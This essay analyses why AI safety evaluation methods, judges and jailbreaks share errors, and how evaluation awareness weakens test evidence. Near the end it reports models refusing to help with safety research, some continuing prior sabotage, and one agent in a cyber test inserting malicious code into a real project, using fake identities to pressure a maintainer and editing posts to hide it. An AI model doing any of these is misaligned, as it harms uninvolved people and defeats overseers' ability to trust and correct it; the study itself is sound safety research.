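Two teams that never communicate can still develop methods that miss the same failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a version of this for computer programs. They studied making critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write their own versions of a program and having the system follow the majority. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to methods of finding faults, which are much closer to elicitation methods.

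Suppose a tester picks methods at random from all those someone might have devised, and let q(x) be the probability that a method picked this way misses failure x.

1. Two methods picked separately both miss a particular failure x with probability q(x)².
2. For a failure chosen at random, the probability that both miss it is the average of q(x)² over all failures, written E[q²].
3. The variance of q, which measures how much the difficulty varies between failures, is defined as Var(q) = E[q²] − (E[q])².

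Rearranging the definition gives

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

A tester who assumes independence would predict (E[q])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every failure is equally hard to find. So if some failures are harder to find than others, two methods will on average miss more failures in common than the tester would predict.

For example, suppose each method misses easy failures 10% of the time and hard failures 90% of the time, and half of the failures are hard. The average miss rate is 50%, so independence predicts that two methods will both miss 25% of failures. The true figure is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 41%, and the difference of 16 points is the variance of the miss rate across failures. The true figure is higher because a miss is evidence that the failure is hard. A failure that one method has missed has a 90% chance of being hard, so a second method will miss it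 82% of the time.

The gap widens as the tester adds methods. In the table, each unsafe model has one failure, and safe models always pass.

| Number of methods | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, in this example | Clean results multiply the odds of safety by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 2.4 (4 if independent) |
| 5 | 3% | 30% | 3.4 (32 if independent) |
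| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 5.7 (1,024 if independent) |

These methods don't influence one another, and their errors are independent for any particular failure. But the Bayesian calculation requires their errors to be independent given only that the model is unsafe. They aren't, because an unsafe model's failure may be easy or hard to detect, and the tester doesn't know which. Ten clean results from these methods are therefore weaker evidence of safety than three conditionally independent ones would be.

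Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect with an invented distribution in which almost 99% of inputs caused no version of a program to fail, and the hardest inputs caused a tenth of the versions to fail. If the versions had failed independently, a majority vote among five would have reduced the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but it reduced the rate by only about two. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, instead of the five that would have been enough under independence.

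Experiments support the general result that related errors reduce the value of extra methods but don't necessarily eliminate it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

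### Choosing methods that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. For elicitation, let q_A(x) and q_B(x) be the probabilities that methods of type A and type B miss failure x. If their errors are independent for each particular failure, the probability that both miss a failure chosen at random is

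E[q_A · q_B] = E[q_A] · E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B).

The covariance is positive if failures that are hard for A to detect also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two methods together miss fewer failures than independence predicts. Suppose A misses half of the failures 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each method alone misses 50% overall, but both miss the same failure only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. Two clean results would therefore multiply the odds of safety by about 11 instead of 4.

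Littlewood, Popov and colleagues found some evidence of this in an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained computer science students either to read the code or to test how the program behaved. The data came from 27 code readers and 36 testers. Some faults were much easier to find by one method than by the other. For example, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

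| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The figures for pairs are calculated from the number of students who missed each fault. The covariance was negative for Program 2 and slightly positive for Program 1, but in both programs combining the methods beat repeating either one. The experiment shows that methods can complement each other, but sixteen faults are too few to show how often they do.

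Using two different methods doesn't always catch more failures than using one method twice. Littlewood and colleagues proved that a mixed pair is better if the tester has no preference between using A twice and using B twice. If one method is much better than the other, repeating it can beat the mixed pair. For example, if A misses each failure 10% of the time and B misses each failure 50% of the time, using A twice leaves 1% of failures undetected, while using both leaves 5%.

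Methods can also become more alike as people improve them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but may also reduce the differences between versions. Something similar could happen if testers refined two elicitation methods on the same set of known failures. Both methods would get better at finding failures like those, but they might continue to miss the same failures of other kinds.

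### Which kind of independence matters

To estimate the covariance, a tester has to know which failures exist. The railway researchers knew because they had planted the failures themselves, and testers can make similar estimates for elicitation methods by using models with planted properties. Without such models, testers have to judge independence from what they know about how the methods work, and philosophers disagree about what testers should look for.

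Wimsatt asked only that methods be at least partly independent. He also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when scientists assume without good evidence that their methods are independent (discussed in Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023, *Robustness analysis*).

Two methods are often considered independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, which Stegenga and Menon call ontic independence. For instance, the philosopher Ian Hacking thought that scientists could trust what they see through several kinds of microscope because the instruments use unrelated physical processes. But methods that look different may share a step. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria, including chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes and the absorption of ultraviolet light. Critics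 replied that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained a little protein that was the real cause. The hypothesis turned out to be right, but if the purification had failed, all six results could have been misleading.

Stegenga and Menon argue that even complete ontic independence isn't enough. The tests for hair colour and blood type in the murder example share no important assumptions, yet their results together count against the conclusion that each supports alone. Stegenga and Menon therefore require conditional independence, which guarantees that each further piece of favourable evidence adds support. But they acknowledge that scientists can rarely be sure this condition holds.

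Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, are more optimistic. They argue that what matters in practice is whether the methods share systematic errors, and that scientists can often investigate this without a complete theory of how each method works. For example, researchers came to trust fMRI, a brain scan that tracks blood oxygen, after electrically stimulating a macaque's brain and finding that the scans responded reliably. On this view, independence is a matter of degree, so ruling out some shared errors is useful even if others remain.

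Kuorikoski and Marchionni also point out that two methods can be independent for one claim and not for another. fMRI and MEG, which detects the currents neurons produce, are fairly independent ways of finding which brain area is active. They are much less independent as evidence of what the brain is doing, because both then rely on the same assumptions about which areas perform which functions. Similarly, two jailbreaks might provide fairly independent evidence of whether a model will answer a request but, if the same judge grades both answers, not of whether the answers are dangerous.

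Their approach seems more useful for safety testing, because a tester can check whether two methods share a judge or a set of questions but can't directly observe whether their errors are independent. Stegenga and Menon are still right that finding no shared parts doesn't prove independence. The difficulty result is another reason for caution, since methods with no shared parts can both be more likely to miss the same hard-to-detect failures.

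### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach rejects independence as a general account of why varied evidence helps. His main example is the jittery movement of tiny particles in water, which Robert Brown observed in pollen in 1827 and Einstein later explained by the motion of molecules. Brown saw the same movement in powdered minerals. The two experiments shared the water, the apparatus and most of their possible errors, so they were far from independent. The mineral result was still informative because it ruled out life as the cause of the movement.

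On Schupbach's account, a new method supports a hypothesis H when it distinguishes H from a rival that earlier results have left standing. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sets out the conditions, which are roughly as follows:

- Earlier methods have already produced the result.
- Both H and a rival, H′, would explain those results.
- H and H′ compete as explanations.
- H makes it very likely that the new method will give the same result, and H′ makes it very likely that it won't.
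- The new method gives the same result.

Together these conditions guarantee that H becomes more probable, but the increase may be small. It depends largely on how plausible the rival was.

Suppose a model refuses a set of fraud requests in chat. A tester assigns a 50% probability to the model refusing to help with fraud in general, 25% to it refusing only these exact wordings, and 25% to it refusing only when it has no tools. If the model also refuses paraphrases, the tester can rule out the wording explanation, and the probability that the model refuses fraud in general rises to 67%. More paraphrases wouldn't raise it further, because the no-tools explanation also predicts that the model will refuse them. A refusal in a task with tools would rule out that explanation.

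If the task had used new wording, it could have ruled out both rival explanations at once. But if the model had then helped with the fraud, the tester would not have known whether the wording or the tools made the difference. Kuorikoski and Marchionni similarly distinguish between changing one feature at a time, which helps to locate an error, and using methods that differ in as many ways as possible, which also guards against errors nobody has thought of. They regard Schupbach's account as a complement to their own, which seems right because a tester can't list every rival explanation.

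Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many comparisons between scientific models, such as climate simulations. Suppose two simulations represent clouds in incompatible ways, and both predict that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. Even if the prediction is true, that doesn't fully explain why the simulations agree. Both must also be suitable for making the prediction, and not just lucky. A scientist who thinks the difference in clouds matters will believe that at most one simulation is suitable, and so can't accept this explanation. If the scientist thinks the difference doesn't matter, both simulations were bound to give the same answer, so the second one has no rival explanation to rule out.

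Harris argues that agreement can still be informative in such cases, and gives the example of a murder investigation. The investigator knows that exactly one person in a room saw the murder and that the others can only guess. If everyone names the same suspect without colluding, that suspect is very probably guilty, even though they can't all have seen the murder. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and three people in the room, two of whom guess at random. The probability that the named suspect is guilty rises from 10% to 40% after one person names them, 70% after two and 100% after three. If everyone had agreed in advance to give the same answer, asking a second person would add no information.

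The criticism does not undermine most uses of Schupbach's account in safety testing, because elicitation methods are experiments on the AI system itself, not theoretical models of it. But the example of the single witness fits a tester who has several methods and doesn't know which one works. *Vindicating methodological triangulation* uses voting theory to reach a similar conclusion, that a researcher unsure which method is appropriate is more likely to get the right answer by using several than by picking one, even if only one is appropriate. However, the investigator knew that someone in the room was a witness, while a safety tester often can't be sure that any available method would detect the failure.

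### Three pairs of elicitation methods

Two paraphrases of a request share the same chat setting, the lack of tools and most of their content, so they share most of their possible errors. If a failure appears only when the model has access to a mailbox, every paraphrase will miss it. By Schupbach's criterion, a paraphrase is still useful for testing whether a refusal depended on the exact wording. Dependence on wording is a plausible explanation, since every model in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues gave unsafe responses to some requests only after rewording. Once varied paraphrases have ruled it out, more of them add little.

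A questionnaire and a task with tools have much less in common, so they look more independent, but independence is useful only if both methods can detect failures. If every model gives the approved answer to the questionnaire, the questionnaire misses every failure, so q_A(x) = 1 for all x and the covariance is zero. The two methods are then conditionally independent, but together they miss exactly the failures that the task misses alone.

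Schupbach's criterion also implies that the value of adding a method depends on which results the tester already has. If a questionnaire gives reassuring results, an obvious rival explanation is that the model has learned to give approved answers but acts differently. A task with tools tests this directly. If a task gives reassuring results, a rival explanation is that the model didn't notice an opportunity to misbehave. A questionnaire that describes the opportunity could reveal what the model would do, but only if the model's answers predict its actions. A tester will therefore probably learn more, in most cases, from adding a task to a questionnaire than from the reverse.

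Whether an attack and fine-tuning are independent depends on the claim being tested. If prompt-based attacks fail to elicit hazardous biology knowledge from a model, the model may have none. The main alternative explanation is that the knowledge is still in the weights but the prompts can't elicit it. Fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the answers can distinguish these explanations. Che and colleagues found a clear case of the second, in which tampering restored knowledge that prompts had barely elicited. The two methods can still share errors, for instance if both use the same flawed questions, or if the ability appears only with tools that neither test provides.

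If the claim is that a deployed model's safeguards stop attackers, jailbreaking and fine-tuning measure different things. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the claim is about, so a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model doesn't refute the claim. It also doesn't confirm the result of a successful jailbreak, because the fine-tuned model might have complied even if the original had resisted every attack.

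If a tester uses the same judge for both methods in any of these pairs, the methods share a possible source of error, like the purified sample in the DNA experiments. A judge that misclassifies subtle but usable help as a refusal can pass an unsafe model whichever method elicited the responses.

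## How far the methods overlap in practice

One way to look for overlap between safety tests is to run many models through them and compare the rankings. Three 2026 studies did this and got very different results.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations covering problems such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring to earn credit). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and used 134 of the models to compare the benchmarks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy and accepting correction, in 904 scenarios that put the model under pressure.

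| | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 13, all from OpenAI | 134, from many developers | 24, from nine developers |
| Tests | 33 evaluations | 8 benchmarks | 37 behaviours in one benchmark |
| Scoring | Various methods | Various methods | One judge, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Mean correlation between tests | 0.107 | 0.10 | 0.540 |
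| Variation that one component or factor explains | 28.2% | 47% | 60.2% |

Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that their evaluations partly reflect tendencies that each model shows across many situations. When they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, the mean correlation almost always stayed below 0.03, so the actual mean of 0.107 is small but unlikely to be chance. The first component explained 28.2% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it looks because, with only 13 models, it explained 15% to 21% even in the shuffled data.

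Evaluations of the same property often agreed. Two tests of sycophancy did, for example, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. A single pair is weak evidence because, with 13 models, the correlation between two unrelated tests can easily fall anywhere from −0.55 to 0.55, and two related tests can look unrelated.

A low average correlation can also hide strong relationships. The mean correlation among the eight benchmarks was almost the same as among OpenAI's evaluations, but HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. All three largely measure how readily a model refuses, but OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to models that refuse less. Reversing its scores raises the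 mean correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78.

### Why the studies disagree

The range of models could explain much of the difference between 0.107 and 0.540. Suppose two tests measure the same trait, and each adds its own unrelated error. If σ²ₜ is the variance of the trait between models and σ²ₑ the variance of each test's error, then

correlation between the tests = σ²ₜ / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ).

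If the trait variance σ²ₜ equals the error variance σ²ₑ, the correlation is 0.5. If the same tests are given to models whose standard deviation on the trait is a third as large, σ²ₜ is a ninth as large and the correlation falls to 0.1. OpenAI's models share a developer and probably much of their training, whereas Petrova and Burden's models ranged from Mistral Large 3, which passed 43% of scenarios, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which passed 90%. Noisier tests would also lower the correlation by raising σ²ₑ.

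Models in a wide sample also differ in general capability. Petrova and Burden found that their general alignment factor had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capability across the 19 models that had both. If capability is related to each behaviour only through that factor, controlling for capability would lower the mean correlation from 0.54 to roughly 0.36. The same kind of adjustment lowered OpenAI's figure from 0.107 to 0.063. Capability therefore explains part of the agreement in both studies, but probably not all of it.

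The studies also compared different properties. OpenAI's evaluations included moral reasoning, cheating on programming tasks and the quality of medical answers, and it isn't obvious that a model good at one should be good at the others. The eight benchmarks included tests that reward opposite behaviour. Petrova and Burden scored every behaviour on the same scale, with the top score for responses that were both appropriate and helpful.

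Petrova and Burden's tests all used the same scale and the same judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and many came from the same scenario-writing tools. A judge biased towards a model's style may raise that model's score on every behaviour. Suppose the 37 tendencies are unrelated, but the judge adds a style bonus to all of a model's scores, and this bonus varies between models as much as each tendency does. The scores for any two behaviours would then have a correlation of 0.5, close to what Petrova and Burden found.

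Petrova and Burden compared the language-model judge's scores with people's scores on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84. That makes a very large bias in the judge's scores less likely, but 50 conversations are only about two per model, too few to detect a bias towards a particular model. They acknowledge that such judges may have systematic blind spots, and that developers may create the pattern by applying similar training to many behaviours at once.

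Scores from the same judge do not always reduce to a single factor. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' answers to HarmBench, all scored by the same two language models. Three underlying abilities predicted the results better than one. These were for handling direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. The copyright ability was the least correlated with the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it. At least some of the general factor in Petrova and Burden's results therefore seems likely to be real, but only rescoring the same conversations with other judges could show how much.

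### What a correlation between tests can show

In psychology, tests have convergent validity when different methods of measuring the same property agree. Method variance is the part of a score that comes from the measurement method. If tests of different properties agree and use the same method, method variance is a likely cause.

The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found line up closely with how each benchmark scores its answers.

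| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for fixed phrases |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but neither belongs mainly to the refusal factor. AdvBench instead groups with the only other benchmark scored by searching for fixed phrases. Method variance would produce this pattern, although with eight benchmarks it could be a coincidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors after the content of the benchmarks and caution that the names do not necessarily describe validated properties. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help show whether the factors reflect the models or the scoring.

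A high correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they measure the same trait, because capability, a shared judge or a habit of refusing indiscriminately could each produce it.

A low correlation also doesn't prove that two tests are independent in which failures they miss, which is what matters for safety. If every model has a failure that neither test can trigger, that failure doesn't affect any model's score, so it doesn't affect the correlation either. The same problem arises when tests are too easy. Stewart and colleagues set aside three other datasets of harmful requests because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. With so little variation between models, the correlation between two such datasets would be mostly noise, even if they missed exactly the same failures.

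### Rewording the judge's instructions

The judge is the easiest shared source of error to study, because researchers can change it while keeping the models' answers fixed. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to label six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 requests. For the same set of DeepSeek V3 answers, the measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version.

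Some versions included an instruction to examine each claim separately, and some gave the judge an expert persona. These differences mattered less than the exact phrasing. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 20 percentage points among three versions that differed only in phrasing, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points across all twelve.

Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate was about 6% under the most lenient instructions and 18% under the strictest. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text made up a quarter of the benchmark, and their rate changed by 39.6 points, enough to account for about ten points of the twelve-point difference. The rate for requests about chemical and biological harm changed by 4.3 points. Findings about weapons therefore depend less on the instructions, but 4.3 points is still large relative to the average rate of 5.5%.

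Comparisons between models were more consistent than the rates. DeepSeek V3 looked the least safe under all twelve versions, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the instructions. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

Zhang also split the instruction versions among three judge models. GLM-5 reported the highest harmful rate, 14.2% on average, probably because of the wording it received rather than because it is a stricter judge. Its four versions were also the ones that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 strictest, and Claude's average with them was about 17%.

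### Judges that miss the same answers

Adding a second judge helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one makes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently judged 30 (11%) harmless. Two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, had similar rates of confident misses. They missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 answers, whereas each would have missed three or four if its errors were unrelated to Jev's.

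Adding Llama-Guard-3 to Jev would reduce the share of harmful answers that both judges miss to about 6%, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the human labels, since every accurate judge would appear to miss a harmless answer that people had labelled harmful.

Lee and colleagues collected ten more answers that Jev had confidently passed but people had labelled harmful. None of the language-model judges they tried, including the most capable, caught more than one of the ten. The answers came from a model trained to get good scores from Jev, so they may be harder to judge than ordinary harmful answers.

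Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of judges provides. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

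Kohli found that item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of this shortfall. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and an item can be easy for people and hard for language models. Difficulty for models could explain more of the overlap. The task was also not a safety test, so the 2.2 figure may not apply to safety judges.

Other studies suggest that the overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, when scoring work against written criteria, language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different type of judge.

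Judges also make their own mistakes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese text. All seven missed most unsafe answers written as acrostics, but other blind spots were specific to particular judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often reach different verdicts on the same input. A second judge can therefore catch some errors, but a unanimous verdict is weak evidence for the kinds of answer that most judges often misjudge.

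### Whether attacks exploit the same weakness

Even with a perfect judge, two attacks may fail against a model for the same reason. Evidence about how attacks work could show whether their results are likely to be independent.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open-weight models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then counted how many of these the two models shared. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength against one was always a good predictor of its success against the other, but when they were dissimilar, it was only sometimes a good predictor.

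In a further experiment, researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. The models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it imitated. This suggests that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer, although imitation may also have changed other things that matter, such as the imitator's writing style.

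When a jailbreak fails against two similar models, the two results are not independent. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found different weaknesses even in models with the same training, so a clean result for one model may not hold for a retrained version.

Transfer between models provides little evidence about whether two different attacks on one model share a mechanism. Research on a common internal direction for refusal is more relevant. Angell and colleagues report that Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal in several open-weight models. Removing each activation's component along that direction stops the models from refusing, and increasing that component makes them refuse even harmless requests.

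If most jailbreaks work by weakening this refusal signal, ten failed jailbreaks might be little better evidence of safety than one, because a developer could have defeated them all by strengthening the signal. The model could still fail against an attack that disguises a request so well that the signal never appears. However, the experiment shows only that removing the signal is enough to stop refusals, not that every successful jailbreak works that way.

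Some attacks depend on different properties of a model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on a model's input with attacks on its internal representations. It begins with two simple networks that give the same output for every input, but whose activations differ by a rotation Q. Any attack on the input changes both networks' outputs identically. But adding δ to the activations changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where w is the set of weights that turns activations into an output.

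For a random rotation, an internal attack designed to have the greatest effect on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second. The standard deviation is 1/√H of the original effect, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that is about 1.6%, so the attack almost never transfers well.

They found a similar pattern in real language models. They optimised "soft prompts" to make one model answer harmful requests. Each soft prompt was a sequence of 80 numerical vectors fed to the model in place of words. These prompts mostly failed on other models, whereas earlier research had found that text attacks can transfer. Internal attacks therefore seem to depend more on the details of a particular model than text attacks do, since text attacks can exploit behaviour that many models share.

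A text attack and an internal attack may not be independent tests of the same model, because both could work by suppressing the same refusal signal. A tester could check this by blocking the internal feature that one attack relies on and seeing whether the other still works. If it does, the attacks differ in at least one important part of how they work, and a clean result from each is more informative than two clean results from the same attack.

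## When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can bias otherwise unrelated methods in the same direction. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every questionnaire, simulated task and attack that it recognises will make it look safer than it is. Changing the questions or the judge doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the model.

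A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a probability r that an unsafe model recognises tests of some kind, in which case it passes them all. If it doesn't recognise them, each test independently has a probability t of exposing it. Then

P(n clean results | unsafe) = r + (1 − r)(1 − t)ⁿ.

With r = 0.4 and t = 0.5, all ten tests miss the problem 40% of the time. If the model instead recognised each test independently with probability 0.4, all ten would miss it only 3% of the time. Assuming safe models always pass, ten clean results therefore multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 2.5, compared with 35 if recognition were independent. More tests of the same kind can't raise the multiplier above 1/r, which is 2.5.

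Recognition can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model believes the people in a scenario are simulated, it may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls this belief simulation awareness. It measures the belief separately from a model's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct, because the two can bias a result in opposite directions.

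### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and mentioning it doesn't necessarily change how the model behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied whether six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters recognised tests and whether they mentioned them.

To measure recognition, they wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They took the average difference between the model's activations for the two versions as a direction, then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along it. When a real user's prompt was paired with a question from an honesty benchmark, the real prompt scored as more like ordinary use in over 70% of pairs at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing the best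 layer inflates this result, and some layers did worse than chance. The real prompts and benchmark questions also differed in topic, style and length, so the scores may partly reflect those differences.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 read 3,000 replies from each model to questions from the same honesty benchmark and found signs of awareness, including weak or ambiguous ones, in 0.2% to 6.1% of them. A prompt's internal score barely predicted whether the reply would mention a test. The correlation was never stronger than 0.19, whether positive or negative, and for most of the models a random direction did at least as well. This is partly because all the prompts were test questions and nearly all the replies scored zero for signs of awareness, which left little variation to predict. Still, the results suggest that a model's not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it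 hasn't recognised one.

Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations of four of the models towards the "evaluation" end of the direction while the models were replying. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for mentioning a test rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. Pushing the other way did not consistently reduce mentions, because there were few to begin with. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested. They did not measure whether the models also became more honest or refused more requests, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether recognising a test changes safety-related conduct.

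Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which changing a model's activations made it behave more as it would in ordinary use. They also cite two 2026 papers, *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, whose titles suggest different answers. Some evaluators already treat the problem as serious. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

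### Would models sabotage safety research?

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to make its tests hard to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the institute ran in 2025 on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as writing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The assistant could sabotage the work by quietly doing it badly. In some scenarios, the model to be changed was the assistant itself.

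The tests used Petri, an open-source tool in which another language model plays the user and generates the results of tool calls. A grading model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. Researchers read a subset of those runs and judged every run they read to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable explanation for a poor choice. They therefore found no sabotage by any of the four models.

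Souly and colleagues checked whether the models could distinguish tests from real use, using records of their own staff working with Claude Code, a programming assistant. They summarised the real tasks and ran the same tasks through their simulated environment. When models had to identify which of two transcripts came from an evaluation, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulated environment contained a sabotage scenario instead of an ordinary task, all the models that took this test distinguished it from real use more reliably.

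So the models found the environment fairly convincing but the tasks suspicious. Better software may not remove the suspicion, because few companies currently ask a model to help rewrite its own values. Souly and colleagues point out that a model would also be suspicious if it received such a task in real use, so the test might still predict its behaviour. This argument is reasonable for tasks that models will one day do routinely, but less convincing for a rare opportunity to cause harm, where a model might use other clues to work out whether anyone is watching.

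With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. Most runs therefore contained neither sabotage nor any mention of a test. This offers only limited reassurance, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

In these tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often openly refused to help with safety research, for instance on the grounds that it was wrong to reduce a model's willingness to report wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.5 refused twice outside the tests as well, when the researchers asked for help with their actual work. One of those requests was only to format text describing the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to confirm a refusal rate, but they show that the refusals weren't confined to simulations.

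UK AISI's April 2026 update covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and early versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. Again, none of the models sabotaged the research spontaneously. The update added a continuation test, in which the model must continue from a record of work that already contains some sabotage, apparently its own. Some models continued the sabotage. The two results are compatible, because a model that would never start sabotaging may still follow the pattern of what came before. But testing only for spontaneous sabotage would have missed this behaviour.

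### Attacks on real people in a cyber test

In July 2026, agents in another of the institute's tests attacked people unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking.

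In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project so that the code would reach the network it had to break into. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

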